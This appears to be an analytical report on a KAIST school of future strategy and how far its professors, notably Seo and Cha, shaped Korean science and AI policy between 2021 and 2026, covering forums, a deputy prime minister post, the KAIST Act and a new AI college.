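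The school's dean, Park Sung-pil, later joined Cha in party work. Digital Today's *Democratic Party launches second AI powerhouse committee* lists Park in the committee's division on global AI and social transition, with Cha as its secretary. The committee was meant to promote bills that follow up on the country's AI law, which put Park close to people who write legislation. It is not public which bills he worked on, if any.

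### Seo's case for technological sovereignty

Yongseok Seo has argued publicly for a particular national strategy more than anyone else at the school. He made his case most fully in *The Era of Gijeonghak*, a column he wrote for The Asia Business Daily in 2024, a month after the government approved its first basic plan for national strategic technologies. "Gijeonghak" is the Korean word for geopolitics with "technology" in place of "land". Seo argues that having advanced technology now affects a country's security and alliances as much as its trade. A country that depends on others for such technology can therefore be put under pressure, he says, so Korea should secure its own.

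The plan covers 12 areas and 50 narrower technologies. Seo had co-chaired its advisory committee and thought well of it, but he proposed five additions:

- more investment in basic science that several of the 12 areas share;
- a system for predicting and nurturing the technologies that will matter in 30 years;
- a clearer idea of how to use a technology once Korea has it, as Japan uses its strength in materials and parts as a lever in its alliances;
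- more effort to keep talented people from leaving;
- partnerships with countries that share Korea's values.

The last of these limits what he means by sovereignty. He writes that self-sufficiency in every technology is neither possible nor desirable, and that countries need each other most for ethics, regulation and technical standards. His position is closer to a bargaining strategy than to economic nationalism, since Korea would hold a few technologies that other countries need and use them as leverage.

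This is a sensible position for a mid-sized exporter, but it depends heavily on choosing the right technologies. Seo's request for a 30-year prediction system suggests that Korea did not yet have a good way to choose them. The column also helps trace his influence because it raises points he thought the plan still lacked or treated too lightly. The government is supposed to update the plan every two years, which made the first revision due around 2026. If that revision contained a 30-year prediction system, Seo could fairly claim credit for it, though a document naming him would be better evidence.

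### Rival proposals in 2025

In the spring of 2025, Seo was one of many offering advice to whoever won the early election on 3 June. The others included several better-known bodies.

The National Academy of Engineering planned a policy forum with the National Assembly Futures Institute (NAFI) at the National Assembly Library for 14 May, and expected the Speaker and members of several parties to attend. According to The Asia Business Daily's *National Academy of Engineering of Korea Proposes Strategies in Three Key Areas*, the academy had written short briefs instead of its usual longer publications because the campaign was moving quickly. It called for a larger power grid under state responsibility, computing infrastructure for AI, Korean foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and better graduate training for engineers.

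The Choi Jonghyun Academic Institute published its report on 8 June, four days after the new president took office and eight days before his planning committee started work. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Administration Launches National Policy Planning Committee* (2025) reports that the committee had about 60 days to settle the government's tasks, so the report was well timed. Seoul National University's Institute for Future Strategy also addressed proposals to the new government, including a chapter on science and industry by Lee Jung-dong, who had co-written the Choi Jonghyun report. Two of the academy's four listed presenters held posts at KAIST, as did one of the Choi Jonghyun report's authors, so a proposal from a "KAIST professor" may have come from a rival of the school.

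The proposals on talent overlap so much that assigning credit would be close to guesswork. Seo wanted Korea to recruit researchers abroad and stop losing its own. The academy wanted to train and attract top engineers. The Choi Jonghyun proposal called for easier visas, better laboratories and help for researchers' families, under the slogan "Brain Home Korea". Relaxed visa rules for scientists would be consistent with all three. Seo's "Global Talent Agency" is more distinctive, so a new agency built on the Singaporean model would be much better evidence of his influence.

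The advice on research funding conflicted. In May, Seo called for "selection and concentration" on national strategic technologies, because Korea cannot match the United States and China in volume. In The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Jonghyun Academic Institute*, the physicist Yeom Han-woong uses the same phrase to describe what has gone wrong. Yeom argues that choosing which technologies to fund suited a country that was catching up with others, but now makes it hard for young researchers outside the chosen fields to get money. Seo's wish for more shared basic science would meet only part of this objection, because a government that funds whatever researchers find interesting is no longer concentrating its funding.

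Seo's recommendation was close to existing policy, so its influence is hard to judge, even though the government could not follow both of the conflicting recommendations. The law on strategic technologies had been in force since 2023, and if the new government kept its list, the simplest explanation would be that the law required one.

### Events from 2021 to 2026

The documented events show the same people appearing under different names. The school acted in its own name in only two of the five.

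| Date | Event | Who acted | Partners and audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Agreement on future strategy | The school | North Gyeongsang Province; its governor attended |
| August 2024 | Forum on regulating strategic technologies, Daejeon | Strategic technology institute | Korean Society for Regulation Studies; researchers from state institutes and a consultancy |
| September 2024 | Lecture at the National Assembly Library | President of KAIST | The Assembly's science committee; open to the public |
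| July 2025 | Forum on physical AI at the Assembly | KAIST, with the strategic technology institute coordinating | One member from each of the two largest parties; legislators and experts |
| May 2026 | Forum on strategy for 2050, Seoul | The school | KISTEP; policy researchers |

The 2021 agreement made the school a partner of the province, whose future strategy group was studying population decline, a planned airport and a city built around AI education. The group's head hoped that regional pilot projects would grow into national strategy. Choi reported that the province had signed a similar agreement two months earlier with POSTECH, a science university there. No joint project between the school and the province has come to light since.

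The August 2024 forum was about rules that might hold back strategic technologies. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and Korean Society for Regulation Studies Hold National Strategic Technology Regulatory*, published before the event, lists talks on small nuclear reactors, AI safety, biotechnology and carbon rules. Seo directed the host institute at the time.

A month later Lee told the Assembly's science committee that Korea should concentrate on "inevitable technologies", those that meet basic human wants for convenience, health and survival. The government's own list was AI semiconductors, advanced biotechnology and quantum technology. Lee replaced quantum technology with climate and energy, saying quantum needed a hundred-year outlook. He also argued that better laws cost nothing and could do more than another trillion won of research money. For self-driving cars, for example, he wanted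 rules as loose as those in the United States, with producers and users sharing the insurance risk. The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee, told Asia Economy that she had invited him after reading his book and had never thought about insurance for such cars. No law on that insurance has been traced to the lecture.

In July 2025 KAIST planned a series of five forums instead of a single lecture. The first was on physical AI, meaning AI built into robots, vehicles and factories. KAIST reports that Choi Hyung-du of the People Power Party and Kim Han-kyu of the Democratic Party co-organised it, and that both called for closer contact between legislators and scientists. Repeated meetings with two parties are a better way for KAIST to keep its influence after a change of president than a book or a speech. However, this is KAIST's own account, and it mentions general agreement but no bill or budget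 request.

The 2050 forum of May 2026 had a much broader agenda. KISTEP was to present five long-term trends from the first year of its national foresight survey, covering society, AI, population, climate and the world order. According to Asia Economy's announcement, Seo was also to chair a discussion of how ministries could coordinate their policies.

### AI as an industry and as a risk

Most of this advice treats AI as an industry that Korea must not lose. Lee predicted in his 2024 lecture that only the United States, China and Korea would have independent AI, and he asked for state support and alliances with South-East Asian and Arab countries. The two main talks at the 2025 forum were about low-power chips and humanoid robots, and KAIST's account of the forum lists no talk on safety.

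Risk came up mainly as a matter of regulation or of social costs. The August 2024 forum covered AI safety in a session on responding to regulation around the world, which treats safety largely as a matter of complying with other countries' rules. On social costs, Cha proposed "AI Transition Insurance" to cover lost income while workers retrained or changed jobs. He compared those workers to people who lost out in the financial crisis of the 1990s through no fault of their own. A speaker announced for May 2026 was to discuss polarisation and declining trust caused by new technology.

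Seo came closest to discussing oversight when he wrote that shared norms and rules mattered more than joint development, but he did not say what the rules should contain. In the published accounts of these events, nobody proposes a way to test powerful AI systems before companies release them, or a public body to run the tests.

The emphasis on industry is understandable. The hosts were mostly responsible for science or industry, the law lists AI among the technologies to develop, and a country without its own AI companies would have less influence over how others build AI. But a school that teaches people to study several possible futures is well placed to examine what happens if AI goes wrong, and its public advice has included surprisingly little on that.

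### A deputy prime minister for science

In May 2025 Seo, speaking as a professor at the school, called for a deputy prime minister for science and technology who would concentrate resources on the strategic technologies.

Korea had already had a deputy prime minister for science and technology for three years in the 2000s, under President Roh Moo-hyun. The Asia Business Daily's *Let Us Reinstate the Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology*, the article that quotes Seo, attributes the post's success to real authority over the research budget. A former vice minister recalled that attendance was better at the science ministers' meetings than at Cabinet.

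By the time Seo spoke, the idea had support from both main parties. In April Yoo Sang-im, the outgoing science minister, had told reporters that the next government should raise his ministry to deputy prime minister level, according to Asia Economy. On 16 April Choi Min-hee introduced a bill to enlarge the ministry and add AI to its name (The Asia Business Daily, *Chairperson Choi Min-hee of the Science and Technology Committee Proposes Bill*). Kim Moon-soo, the People Power Party's candidate for president, also promised to create the post. The article quoting Seo predicted that it would return whoever won.

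The post of deputy prime minister for science had returned by 2026, when Herald Business' *KAIST College of AI holds vision ceremony* gave Bae Kyung-hoon's title as deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT. The ministry had kept its old name, so the government did not adopt Choi Min-hee's bill unchanged. Bae has the rank Seo asked for, but no document connects Seo to the change, and it would almost certainly have happened without him. The title also does not show that Bae has the budget authority that made the earlier post effective, and Seo's argument depended on that authority.

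### The KAIST Act

The second proposal is Cha's amendment to make future strategy part of KAIST's legal mission, which Lee supported after his lecture in September 2024. Lee argued that a defined mission would let the university focus more on research in this field.

Lee was speaking for KAIST, but Cha had a post at the school and had worked in the field the amendment would promote. This could mean that the school's staff contributed to the amendment, or only that Cha believed in the subject he taught. Asia Economy reported the request and the amendment together without saying which came first, so Lee may have been supporting a bill Cha had already prepared.

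The proposal got further than most, from a public request to a draft law with a named sponsor, but there is no known vote on it and no sign that the Assembly adopted it. No other advocates are known. If the amendment passed, the school would probably gain more than any other part of KAIST, since a legal duty to study national strategy would strengthen its case for money and staff. Legislators would have reason to ask whether the change served the country or mainly the university.

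### The school in late 2026

Choongsik Bae, who succeeded the school's founder as president of KAIST, was inaugurated on 10 August 2026 and promised to bring AI into every subject, according to Money Today's *'Bae Chung-sik Era' at KAIST, AI Daejeon Announced* (2026). Later that month he set out five strategies for his three-year term, on AI, links with industry, administration, carbon and international exchange. 정 (2026), in *'Beyond Now' 외친 배충식 KAIST 총장 "AI에 지배당해선 안 돼*, reports that he wants KAIST to become a platform for national innovation and says people must lead AI rather than be ruled by it. The article does not mention the school.

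KAIST has created a department whose subject overlaps with the school's. Its board approved a College of AI with four departments in December 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST to Establish AI College with 300 Students* describes one of them, AI Futures, as training people to shape national AI strategy by covering ethics, policy, economics and rules for algorithms. Each department was to start with five full-time professors, and graduate teaching was due to begin in autumn 2026.

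At least one of those professors, Seung Kyum Kim, came from the school. Kim, who studies urban planning and climate risk, moved his main post in 2026 to what he calls the Department of AI and Futures Studies. He remains a joint professor at the school and directs its master's programme in future strategy. Yang kept his main post at the school and added an adjunct post in the department.

There is no evidence that KAIST has closed the school or merged it with the new department. The school still has a dean, a master's programme and students. The list of KAIST appointments that 박 published in July 2026 names no head of the school, but it covers mainly college deans and senior administrators, so the omission means little. The school may still be losing influence in AI policy, the field where governments now most want advice, to the new department, which can call on some of the same professors.

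The two will also become harder to tell apart. Money Today's *All 750 KAIST professors to become adjunct faculty of the 'AI College'* (2026) reports that Bae said all 750 KAIST professors will become adjunct members of the College of AI. Once they do, an adjunct title there will be almost no evidence of where a professor's advice comes from.
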